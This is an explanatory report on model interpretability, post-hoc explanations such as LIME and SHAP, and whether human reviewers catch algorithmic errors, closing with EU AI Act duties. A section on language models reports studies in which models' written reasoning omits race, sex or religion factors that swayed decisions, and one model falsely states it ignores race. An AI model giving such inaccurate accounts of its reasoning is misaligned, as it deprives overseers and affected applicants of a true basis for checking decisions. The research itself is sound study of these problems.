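Rudin called it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate, at least for records with meaningful features such as age or income. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Understanding the results helped her team correct the data, which improved accuracy far more than changing the algorithm did. Comparisons on fixed datasets don't measure this benefit. But a team could also use a readable model to find faults in the data, then train an opaque model on the corrected data.

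Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, compared models on ten datasets. The AUCs below are for EBMs without pair terms:

| Dataset | Logistic regression | EBM | Random forest | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia deaths | 0.837 | 0.853 | 0.845 | 0.848 |
| Reoffending | 0.727 | 0.743 | 0.674 | 0.745 |
| Intensive-care deaths | 0.793 | 0.834 | 0.860 | 0.847 |
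| Average of all ten | 0.853 | 0.866 | 0.855 | 0.866 |

The EBM matched or beat both opaque models on six of the ten datasets. Its worst result was on one of the two intensive-care datasets, where it scored 0.026 below the random forest. Caruana helped develop EBMs and co-wrote the study, so independent comparisons would be stronger evidence.

Other researchers are less optimistic. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) reports that newer additive models often lag behind boosted trees and transformers, the type of neural network used in language models. A likely reason, given in *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), is that GAMs lose accuracy when the outcome depends on many features acting together. The paper still describes them as competitive on tabular data, particularly for small datasets. Adding terms for larger combinations of features would help, but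 *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) notes that the number of terms grows exponentially, so developers usually stop at pairs.

Performance can depend more on which readable model is chosen than on whether the model is readable or opaque. *XNNTab* (2025) tested several models on seven datasets, using an F1 score averaged over the possible outcomes. On one dataset, logistic regression was close to boosted trees, at 0.701 against 0.716. On another, it scored 0.358 against 0.974, but a single decision tree scored 0.932 and the paper's own readable neural network scored 0.955.

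For some tasks, it is also hard to predict which readable model will do best. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. When the task was to predict a quantity, EBMs were among the best methods, and a dataset's characteristics reliably indicated which method would do better. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as default or reoffending, no method was consistently best and those characteristics gave little guidance, so a lender would have to try several methods. The study compared readable methods only with each other, so it doesn't measure what a lender gives up by rejecting opaque ones.

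The results fit a weaker version of Rudin's claim. With ordinary tables of records, a good readable model is often, but not always, about as accurate as an opaque one. When an opaque model is slightly more accurate, some of the difference may come from patterns such as the asthma rule, which improve the test score but would harm patients. An organisation should find out where the extra accuracy comes from before deciding whether it is worth having.

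### What a reader can still miss

*Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) notes that generalised additive models (GAMs) with similar performance can display very different patterns. Chang's team fitted several GAMs to the same data on 6,172 defendants in Florida. One showed almost no effect of race on reoffending, while a slightly less accurate spline model showed a strong effect. The first model's training method favoured a few strong features, so it had probably attributed much of the effect of race to features correlated with it. An auditor who saw only that model might wrongly conclude that race made no difference.

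Models that rely on few features may also do worse for small groups. On US census records, the version that favoured strong features had 5% higher error overall than a standard EBM, but 19% higher error for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "other".

Some fitting methods smooth away details that would help a reader find problems in the data. In one of the intensive-care datasets, patients whose blood oxygen hadn't been measured were assigned the average value, 332. These patients were healthier than most, so the EBM's risk curve dropped sharply at exactly 332, which would make a careful reader suspicious. The spline model smoothed the drop away and underestimated the risk for other patients with similar values. The EBM also showed dips in risk near blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225, which the spline hid. These dips probably occur because doctors treat patients more aggressively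 above those thresholds.

A model with readable rules can also be too large to read in full. Caruana's team trained a GA2M to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It matched the best opaque model, with an AUC of 0.783, but had 3,956 features and 4,456 terms. At one minute per term, reading it would take 74 hours. The team instead examined three patients and, for each, the six terms that raised the predicted risk most. This can explain why a patient has a high score, but it would miss errors like the asthma rule, which lowers the predicted risk. A reader looking for such errors would start with the terms that lower the risk most.

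People who read a model's rules can also miss a wrong rule that looks sensible. Suppose the makers of the health-spending tool had used a GAM. Its curves would have shown that people with more diagnoses and higher past bills tend to cost more, and a doctor would probably have approved every curve. The bias against Black patients came from using cost as the label, so it would not have appeared as an odd curve. To find it, someone would have had to compare the scores with a measure of health, as Obermeyer's team did.

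## Explanations produced for opaque models

An organisation that wants to keep an opaque model can run a second program to explain its predictions. These *post-hoc explanations* leave the model and its accuracy unchanged. The best-known methods are LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction, and counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have altered the decision.

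The next two examples use an invented pneumonia model that halves the predicted risk of death for anyone with asthma:

| | No asthma | Asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blood pressure | 10% | 5% |
| Low blood pressure | 30% | 15% |

The patient whose prediction needs explaining has asthma and low blood pressure, so her predicted risk is 15%. This table is small enough to read directly, but LIME and SHAP work in much the same way on a neural network with 46 features.

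### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which fits a simple model to the opaque model's behaviour around a single case:

1. Make altered copies of the patient by switching off some of her features at random.
2. Get the opaque model's prediction for each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is smaller the less it resembles the patient.
4. Fit a weighted sum of a few features to these predictions.
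5. Show the user the contribution of each feature in the sum.

In step 4, the software minimises the total of:

π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here z is a copy, f(z) is the opaque model's prediction, g(z) is the simple model's prediction, and π(z) is the weight of the copy.

If the weight halves with each feature changed, LIME gives asthma a contribution of −11.7 percentage points and low blood pressure +13.3. The simple model predicts 16.1% for the patient instead of 15%, because a sum cannot exactly reproduce a rule that halves the risk. If each change instead cuts the weight to a tenth, the contributions become −14.1 and +10.9, so asthma replaces low blood pressure as the main reason.

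Ribeiro's team acknowledged that there may be no simple model that faithfully approximates a very non-linear one, even for inputs close to the case being explained. They suggested measuring how well the simple model fits and showing the user the result.

LIME can expose serious faults. In one test, a classifier trained to distinguish newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity correctly classified 94% of held-back posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and plainly had nothing to do with religion. On a new set of web pages, its accuracy was only 57.3%. A version trained without many of these words did worse on the held-back posts, at 88.6%, but better on the web pages, at 69.0%. People recruited online, who were not machine-learning experts and had not been told which words to distrust, could usually tell from the explanations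 which version was better.

### SHAP

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed, starts from the model's average prediction and divides the difference between that and the patient's prediction among her features. Suppose 10% of patients have asthma, 20% have low blood pressure, and the two are unrelated. The average prediction depends on what the software knows about the patient:

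| Known features | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| None | 13.3% |
| Asthma | 7.0% |
| Low blood pressure | 28.5% |
| Both | 15.0% |

Adding the asthma first lowers the prediction by 6.3 points, while adding it after the low blood pressure lowers the prediction by 13.5 points. SHAP averages the two orders, which gives contributions of −9.9 points for asthma and +11.6 for low blood pressure. Added to the average prediction of 13.3%, these give exactly 15%.

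With n features, the contribution of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of the other features. |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the average prediction when only the values of those features are known. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, it is always one half.

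The formula comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. Lundberg and Lee showed that no other way of adding up contributions has all three of these properties:

- The contributions add up to the prediction.
- A missing feature contributes nothing.
- If the model changes so that a feature has a larger effect, whatever the other features are, its contribution does not fall.

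LIME's usual weights can violate the first or third property.

With 46 features there are about 70 trillion combinations, so the software has to estimate the averages. It often simplifies this by assuming that the features are independent, which can change the explanation. In the earlier hospital example, every asthmatic owns an inhaler and nobody else does. The model uses only asthma and predicts 5% for asthmatics, compared with an average of 10.4%. Assuming independence, the software attributes the whole −5.4 points to asthma. If it accounts for the correlation instead, it attributes −2.7 points to each feature, because knowing whether a patient owns an inhaler reveals whether they have asthma. An auditor could wrongly conclude from this that the model uses the inhaler.

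### Counterfactual explanations

A refused borrower may care more about what would have changed a score than about how it was produced. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) gave the example of an applicant who earns £30,000 and learns that the lender would have approved her if she earned £45,000. Ideally, a counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change that would have led to a different result.

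The loan applicant in the first section had a 25% predicted risk of default, and the lender's limit was 20%. Any of these changes would have brought her just under the limit or further below it:

- one missed payment instead of two
- debt payments of 28% of her income instead of 40%
- six years in her job instead of three

The smallest change depends on how the lender compares years with percentages. Wachter's team therefore suggested giving people several counterfactuals and considering which features those people can change. The explanations should help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time, whether or not the law requires the lender to give reasons. The lender does not have to reveal the rest of the model, so the method can also protect trade secrets.

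A counterfactual explanation describes only the model. It does not imply that staying in a job for six years makes anyone more likely to repay a loan. Wachter's team said that producing such an explanation requires no knowledge of cause and effect.

### Whether a doctor would have seen the asthma rule

LIME or SHAP would probably have revealed the asthma rule to a doctor who checked the full explanation for an asthmatic patient. The doctor would see that asthma had lowered the predicted risk and know that this made no medical sense. A data scientist without medical training might take the rule for an interesting discovery.

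There would be little to notice in the other patients' explanations. In the invented hospital, nine out of ten patients have the entry "no asthma", and SHAP gives it a contribution of only +0.6 points. Even an asthmatic's explanation might leave asthma out if the software listed only the largest contributions. Data scientists interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) typically looked at the top five to ten features. In the additive pneumonia model, asthma changed the log-odds by only about 0.2, compared with at least 1 for a very high fever.

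Ribeiro's team had a partial solution to this problem. Their software chooses a small set of cases whose explanations together cover as many important features as possible, which would make a doctor more likely to see an asthmatic patient's case. But it gives priority to features that matter in many cases, so a rare condition might still not appear.

A counterfactual explanation would be the plainest statement of the rule. Suppose the hospital sends home a patient with asthma because her predicted risk is 0.9%, just below its 1% limit. Her explanation could be that she would have stayed in hospital if she did not have asthma. But the patient is the person most likely to receive this explanation, and she may be pleased to go home and trust the hospital's judgement. Many systems might not explain the decision because it looks favourable, although Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations for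 favourable decisions too. A program that suggests only changes people can make would also leave out a history of asthma.

None of these methods would have helped much with the earlier heart failure example, because a doctor would have expected the small increase in risk they showed.

Murdoch and colleagues distinguish a model's *predictive accuracy* from an explanation's *descriptive accuracy*, which is how well it describes what the model has learned. With the asthma rule, the explanation could correctly describe the model and the model could correctly predict deaths in hospital, but sending asthmatics home would still be dangerous.

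### Finding errors that nobody has named

Ribeiro's team also tested whether explanations help people notice a fault in a classifier. They deliberately trained one on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then showed 27 graduate students ten predictions, including a husky on snow that the classifier had called a wolf and a wolf without snow that it had called a husky. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

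This test was easy in some ways because the students had all studied machine learning, snow is easy to see, and two of the ten predictions were visibly wrong. In the pneumonia records, by contrast, the low death rate among asthmatics made the rule look right.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran a harder test in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a background blur to the training images of one class, so that a neural network would learn to associate the mark with that class. For example, they put the tag on hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. They counted a network as faulty if adding the mark to other images switched its prediction to that class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

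The team tested three types of explanation on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. Heat maps highlight the parts of an image that affected the prediction. Concept tests measure how much a concept the user chooses, such as stripes, affected the prediction. Training-image rankings list the training images that most influenced a prediction. The team did not test LIME, SHAP or counterfactuals.

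On hand X-rays with the tag, the faulty network's heat maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to a map highlighting only the tag, where 1 means identical. A sound network's heat maps also tended to highlight the tag, scoring 0.46 to 0.61, so they could raise a false alarm. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

The team then compared the two networks' heat maps on X-rays without the tag, to simulate a user who did not know about it. The similarity was 0.75 for one heat-map method but only 0.35 to 0.39 for the other three, which is weak by the team's own guidelines. The maps therefore often differed, so this result is less damaging to the methods than the team's conclusion that they could not reveal the fault. But a user normally has only one network, and a map of an image without the tag cannot highlight the tag. Similarly, explanations for patients without asthma would give a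 doctor little reason to suspect the asthma rule.

To find out whether people could spot the fault, the team asked 200 participants how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The table gives the median ratings:

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warned of possible faults | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warned of possible faults |
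|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-image ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among participants who were not warned, explanations lowered the median rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and people who saw training-image rankings gave the sound model a 3 as well. Only the group given both a warning and a concept test leaned towards rejecting the faulty model, and a concept test works only if the user chooses the right concept. One-point differences deserve little weight, since warned participants without explanations rated the faulty model above the sound one.

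*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, a reply from the same year (2022), proposes a way to compare all types of explanation when the fault is unknown. It argues, more optimistically, that some may detect the fault. A person would still have to recognise the fault from the explanation.

### When explanations disagree

Different methods can explain the same prediction differently. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several methods and 21 had often seen them disagree. One had seen a past bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

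Krishna's team turned the interviewees' ideas of disagreement into measures. *Feature agreement* is the fraction of top features that two explanations share, and *rank agreement* is the fraction that they also put in the same position. In the LIME example, the two sets of weights have the same two features in opposite orders, so feature agreement is 1 and rank agreement is 0. The team compared six methods on four real datasets and found that the methods often disagreed.

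Krishna's team showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. The team also noted that a developer who wants to hide a model's bias can produce misleading explanations.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that developers can control how much different explanation methods disagree. It treats explanations as one source of evidence alongside testing and debugging. Agreement would make explanations less confusing but would not make the model safer. For example, every method could correctly show that asthma lowers the predicted risk, and the model would still be making that error.

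### Reasons that language models give

A language model can write its own explanation. Many models produce a *chain of thought*, a written line of reasoning, before they answer. An employer might read the chain of thought to check why a model rejected an applicant, but it may leave out a factor that affected the decision.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) changed the names on real résumés to suggest a different race or sex and asked models whom to interview. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet's interview rates were 10 to 11% higher for Black and female candidates. Changing the name reversed the decision for 63 résumés, and the model's reasoning did not mention race or sex as a factor in any of those cases.

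That study tested factors the researchers had chosen in advance. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for others. One language model reads a few applications and suggests factors that might matter. The software creates two versions of each application, with and without a factor, and checks whether the decisions differ more often in one direction than chance would explain. If they do, it reports the factor, provided the tested model cited it as a reason in no more than 30% of the pairs with different decisions.

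The team tested seven models on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. Some of the unstated factors were:

| Decision | Model | Factor that helped the applicant | Increase in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job interview | QwQ-32B | Ability to speak Spanish | 4.0 points |
| Loan | Gemma 3 27B | Good English | 4.8 points |
| Loan | Gemma 3 27B | Formal writing | 4.4 points |
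| Loan | Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority religion | 3.7 points |
| University place | QwQ-32B | Being female | 6.0 points |

Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two versions of a loan application that differed only in a sentence about religion. It treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and as acceptable in the other.

To check their method, Arcuschin's team instructed a model to favour or penalise certain applicants. The software found 34 of the 40 biases that the model was told to hide, and correctly excluded all 40 that it was told to state. But the software cannot test a factor that no person or model has suggested, and the altered applications may differ in unintended ways. People must also still judge whether a factor is legitimate. If a medical model openly gave asthma as a reason to send patients home, the software would exclude asthma because the model had stated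 it.

Mentioning a factor also does not show whether it affected the decision. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned applicants' race or sex far more often than the other models, sometimes only to dismiss it as irrelevant. Training a model to reason at length did not clearly lead it to disclose more factors, since QwQ-32B and a related model without such training left the same number unstated in the loan test.

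More recently, *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) found a model making a false general claim about itself. Models in the study judged how far to trust a person's report. One model, Luna, stated that it did not adjust for race, but on average it gave Black people's reports more credence. The estimated difference was between 0.010 and 0.092, depending on how the study treated sessions in which the model declined to answer.

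### Changing a language model's internal values

Telling a model to ignore race and sex did not reliably work in Karvonen and Marks's tests, so they tried changing its *activations*, the numbers a neural network calculates as it processes a text. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the model on texts that differ in the race or sex of the person described, and average the activations for each group.
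2. Take the difference between the two averages, adjusted for how much each activation normally varies. This gives a direction associated with race or sex.
3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction.
4. Whenever the model processes a new application, move its activations to the midpoint along that direction and leave everything else alone.

Suppose the averages for two groups are 1 and 5 along the direction for race. The midpoint is 3, so the software changes an applicant's value of 4.5 to 3. The general formula is:

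new activations = old activations − (position − midpoint) × direction

The researchers used the midpoint because setting the value to zero left some models unable to give valid answers.

In four models with public weights, the method reduced differences in interview rates to below 2.5%, and usually below 1%. It also worked when a résumé suggested race only through a college, such as the historically Black Morehouse College. On a general knowledge test, three of the models lost about 1 percentage point or less, and Gemma 3 12B lost 3.7. An employer that uses a vendor's model over the internet could not apply the method itself, because the method requires access to the model's activations.

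The method removes only the biases that researchers name. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) estimated how much weight 29 models gave to qualifications and personal characteristics across 177 occupations. The models favoured female and Black candidates but penalised disabled ones. Changing the directions for race and sex might leave the penalty for disability in place.

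The pneumonia team would have faced the same limit, since they could have looked for an asthma direction only if they already suspected asthma. In the invented hospital, moving asthmatics to the midpoint would also probably have left their predicted risk between 5% and 11%, far below the 25% risk at home.

### Testing instead of explaining

Weld noted an argument that explanations matter much less than performance. Doctors prescribe some drugs without fully understanding how they work, because trials show that patients do better with them. On this view, a hospital should likewise judge a model by its results and not rely on explanations that may be incomplete or misleading. The experiments by Adebayo and colleagues and the conflicts between methods give this argument considerable support.

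The argument is strongest when a decision does not affect the outcome and the outcome is known for everyone. If a model predicts how many patients will arrive at an emergency department tomorrow, the hospital can count them and check the prediction. A good record of predictions over several years would be better evidence than any explanation.

Testing helps only if it measures what happens when people act on the model's recommendations. A drug trial gives patients the drug and records what happens to them. The pneumonia test set recorded deaths among patients treated in hospital, not what would have happened if they had been sent home, so the rule that asthma lowers risk improved the model's test score. Lenders have a similar problem when they test a model only on people who received loans.

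A trial of the model's recommendations would measure the right outcome, but explanations could still help researchers design it. In the invented hospital, an explanation that pointed to asthma would let them test asthmatics alone, with about 50 people in each group instead of about 4,000. Even that trial would cause about ten deaths, so a doctor who had seen the explanation would have good reason to correct the model first.

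## Whether human reviewers catch the model's errors

Public agencies that use risk scores usually leave the final decision to a person, such as a judge or caseworker, and many laws require this. The reviewer is meant to notice wrong scores even when nobody found the fault in testing. In most experiments so far, reviewers missed many of the model's errors, and in some they did worse than people who had no model.

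### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs at least five things to correct a tool's mistakes. A doctor deciding whether to send home an asthmatic with pneumonia would have had only some of them:

- **Information the model lacks.** The doctor could know that asthmatics had survived because of intensive care, which the model's records left out.
- **A reason to doubt this case.** The doctor would see a predicted risk of, say, 0.9%. Nothing about that number suggests that asthma lowered it.
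- **Time.** A doctor in a crowded emergency department might have a few minutes.
- **Authority.** Doctors can normally overrule a model, although a hospital short of beds might question one who did so often.
- **Later news of the outcome.** If the patient died at home, the doctor might never hear about it.

Most seriously, reviewers have no reason to doubt the model's estimate. A doctor who knows that asthma is dangerous may assume that the 0.9% already accounts for it, since a history of asthma was one of the inputs.

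Learning how patients fared could even mislead the doctor. If the doctor overrules the model and admits asthmatics, nearly all of them will recover in intensive care, so most of the admissions will look unnecessary. To see that the overrides were right, the doctor would have to know how many of these patients would have died at home.

### Automation bias

People tend to defer to automated advice without checking it carefully enough, which researchers call *automation bias*. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed the evidence and described two kinds of error. In an omission error, people fail to act because the system gave no alert, as when a doctor doesn't consider intensive care for a patient whom the model labelled low-risk. In a commission error, they follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when a doctor sends home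 a patient who is visibly struggling to breathe. Experts make both errors, and training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

London police officers judged face-recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. But people also reject good advice. US judges, for example, have often overruled recommendations to release defendants.

Reviewers can therefore add errors as well as remove them. Suppose a share e of a model's yes-or-no recommendations is wrong, and a reviewer reverses a share c of the wrong ones and a share w of the right ones. Then:

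error rate after review = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w

If the model is wrong in 10% of cases, and the reviewer reverses 30% of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the right ones, the error rate rises to 11.5% (7% from errors the reviewer leaves in place and 4.5% from errors the reviewer introduces). To lower the error rate, this reviewer would have to reverse fewer than 3.3% of the right recommendations. If the model were wrong in 1% of cases, the limit would be 0.3%.

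### Clinicians given deliberately biased predictions

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether explanations help clinicians notice a biased model. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states between April 2022 and January 2023, according to The Hospitalist. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the patients had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some descriptions came with a model's prediction.

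The team had deliberately biased some of the models. One rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. The team also gave 226 of the clinicians, chosen at random, a heat map of the chest X-ray.

Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, put the clinicians' accuracy without a model at about 73%. Predictions changed it as follows:

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy |
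|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered only about two of the 11 points that clinicians lost when using the biased models. Healthcare Dive reported that this improvement was not statistically significant.

These clinicians had each patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and X-ray, and they could disagree with the model. But the reason to doubt it was hard to recognise from the heat maps. For patients over 80, the map highlighted areas of low bone density, so the clinician had to work out that the model was using bone as a sign of age. Michael Sjoding, one of the researchers, told Axios that the map for a model biased to diagnose heart failure in overweight patients highlighted body fat (*AI guardrails can fall short in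 health care*, 2023). A line of text saying that asthma had lowered the predicted risk would be much easier to understand, so the study is weaker evidence against explanations of that kind. Clinicians may also take more care with real patients than with written descriptions.

Heat maps may add little even when the model is good. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and a heat map. The increase from adding the heat map was not significant.

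### Seeing the model's formula

If the model itself is readable, a reviewer doesn't need a separate explanation. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a readable model helps people notice mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model.

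The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups. One group had no model. The other four received identical predictions from a model that computed a weighted sum of either two or eight features, with the weights either shown or hidden. These participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price.

People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. But on typical apartments, they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model with hidden weights. Both groups would have done better on average by copying the model.

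The team also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was much too high. People who could see the formula, including the weight for bathrooms, corrected this prediction less than people who couldn't. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who saw the formula made larger errors than those whose model had hidden weights, and people with no model did best. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US median, gave similar results.

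The researchers suspected that the formula distracted people from the apartment. In a later experiment, they added a note saying the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. People also corrected mistakes better in an experiment where they estimated every price before seeing the model.

A hospital could copy the second idea by asking doctors to record their own judgement before they see the score. A warning about unusual patients would help less with asthma, because asthma is common.

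These results weaken the case for readable models less than they may seem to, because a formula can help the person who approves a model even if it distracts the person who uses it. The pneumonia team was looking for absurd rules and read them before any doctor used them, with no patient waiting, whereas Poursabzi-Sangdeh's participants were trying to price an apartment.

### Hiring with a biased recommender

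In hiring, a reviewer may have no way to recognise bias from a single case. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States to fill four jobs, choosing three of five candidates to interview for each, with four minutes per job. Four candidates were similarly qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was plainly unsuitable. Participants saw no recommendations for the first job and simulated AI recommendations for the other three.

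The table shows how often people chose more White than non-White candidates for high-status jobs:

| Share of AI recommendations favouring White candidates | Share of people who favoured White candidates |
|---|---|
| No recommendations | 49% |
| Neutral (one White and one non-White candidate) | 49% |
| 74% | 75% |
| 100% | 90% |
| 26% | 25% |
| 0% | 9% |

The 74% figure came from the team's tests of real language models on résumés. At this level of bias, people reproduced the recommendations almost exactly. The recommendations influenced even those who rated them as poor. When the AI favoured only non-White candidates for high-status jobs, these people's preference for White candidates fell by about 45 points.

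Participants had little chance of detecting the bias. If an unbiased tool picked two of the four qualified candidates at random, both would come from the same racial group a third of the time. Each participant saw only one job with the most extreme bias and one with moderate bias. They also lost nothing by following the recommendation, because the four candidates were about equally good. An employer would have to compare hundreds of decisions to find the pattern, which a reviewer working on one vacancy can't do.

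Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, made the bias much easier to see. Their team at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose between the applicants in 12 pairs, either for a job adding up numbers or for a loan in a trust game. The applicants were real people who had already done these tasks.

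One group of professionals worked without AI. Another received advice from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality, and the rest received advice from a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men. The screen showed how the model rated each feature, so users of the generic model could see that an applicant lost marks for being a woman. The researchers also warned these users that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

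The professionals were nevertheless just as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, partly because people overrode it to suit their own preferences. Before the task, 60% had said they preferred German applicants, and Germans and Italians each tended to favour their own nationality.

Reviewers need a motive to correct a model as well as the ability to do so, and this experiment tested their willingness more than their skill. The researchers paid the professionals according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed, so some may have followed the generic model because they expected it to pick better applicants. In later interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

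Some evidence from a real recruitment platform favours human involvement. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared recruiters who searched a CV database themselves with automatic matching and with a combination of the two. The recruiters' own lists were fairer by gender than the AI's, and more deliberation led to fairer results. This supports giving reviewers more time, but searching for candidates is a different job from checking a finished recommendation.

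### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found three approaches. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as EU data-protection law does. Others require that officials have discretion to depart from the algorithm's recommendation. The most demanding require "meaningful" oversight, in which the official can overrule the algorithm, understands how it works and considers other relevant information.

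He argued that none of these offers reliable protection. A token human signature may be enough to avoid a ban on solely automated decisions. Officials with discretion often use it badly, and explanations can increase their trust in wrong advice. An agency also contradicts itself when it buys a tool because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to judge when the tool's predictions are wrong.

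Green's second objection is that these policies can do harm by making a faulty tool seem acceptable. An agency can advertise the tool's accuracy, answer critics by pointing to the human reviewer, and blame that reviewer when something goes wrong. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false face-recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work and denied that the technology had failed. Yet he admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the arresting officers had not chosen it.

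Green proposed that before using a tool, an agency should have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the tool is suitable for the decision and that the planned form of human review works. The public would then review the report, and the agency could not use the tool without approval. Adding a reviewer would not make an untrustworthy tool acceptable.

People also make mistakes without a model. The clinicians in Jabbour's study got about 27% of their diagnoses wrong on their own, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh's participants estimated the prices of typical apartments less accurately without a model than with one. People are also harder to audit. An auditor can submit the same application to a model a thousand times under different names, but a loan officer would soon notice. Researchers can still test many employers at once. In a 2004 study that Wilson and colleagues cite, résumés with White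 names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black names. But such a study can't show why a particular recruiter rejected a particular applicant.

This reply is a good argument against banning models, which Green did not propose. He accepted that algorithms can be more accurate and consistent than officials, and called it imprudent to rely on human judgement for every decision. He objected that governments assume, without checking, that a person and a model together will do better than either alone. He also cited some contrary evidence, an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their tool's errors. Such mixed evidence makes it more important to test each arrangement separately.

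Pointing to human bias can also make people too favourable towards AI. The University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* reported that people who first thought about the limits of human decision-making viewed AI more favourably, while those who first considered AI became more critical of human decision-makers. Neither reaction shows whether people or AI make fewer errors.

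### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act relies partly on human reviewers, but it also has rules for the people who build the tools. It puts its heavier duties on "high-risk" systems, most of which it lists by use in an annex, Annex III. The list includes these uses in credit, hiring and justice:

- **Credit:** assessing individuals' creditworthiness or giving them a credit score, but not detecting financial fraud.
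- **Hiring and employment:** targeting job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates, as well as decisions on promotion or dismissal and the monitoring of staff.
- **Justice:** helping police and other law-enforcement bodies to assess the risk that someone will offend or reoffend, and helping judges to research facts and law or apply the law to a case. The Act bans predictions of crime based solely on profiling or personality traits.

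The main duties fall on the supplier, which the Act calls the "provider", and the organisation that uses the system, the "deployer". The last column applies them to the pneumonia model as an illustration:

| Duty | What the Act requires | What it might have done about the asthma rule |
|---|---|---|
| Data governance | The supplier must examine where the data came from, what they are assumed to measure, and any gaps or likely biases, and must use data that suit the system's purpose | Drawn attention to the lack of patients treated at home |
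| Documentation | The supplier must describe the system's design, data and testing, make it keep logs, and give users instructions that cover its limitations | Warned doctors that the score predicts death under hospital care |
| Human oversight | The supplier must make effective oversight possible, and the user must assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority | Allowed a doctor to overrule the score |
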